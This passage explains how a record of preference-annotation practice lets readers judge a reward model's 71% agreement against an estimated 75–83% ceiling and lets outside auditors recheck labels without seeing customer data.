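| Ceiling | Between 75% and 83% against one annotator's choice |
| Reward model's score | 71% against one annotator's choice, with a margin of error of about 5 points |
| Released | Every vote, with anonymous annotator numbers; prompts and replies withheld |

A reader can tell from the record that the reward model's 71% is probably only 4 to 12 points below the best possible score, apart from sampling error. The record also shows that annotators who worked before 9 March had no instruction to check deadlines, so the designers should compare the labels from the two periods before combining them.

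Recording how a project used each answer also helps prevent readers from drawing the wrong conclusions from the annotation form. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, for example, annotators could mark their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers used these marks only to select pairs for relabelling, but a reader who saw only the form might assume that they also influenced training.

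The same record would work for robot clips, with clip length and camera angle in place of the prompts. If a program supplied the labels, its reward formula and error settings would replace the details about annotators.

A company could complete almost all of this without revealing a customer's question or a model's reply. Readers would still have to trust the entries, but an outside auditor with access to the raw votes could recalculate the agreement rate, the ceiling and the number of discarded pairs, and check the published instructions against the ones annotators saw.
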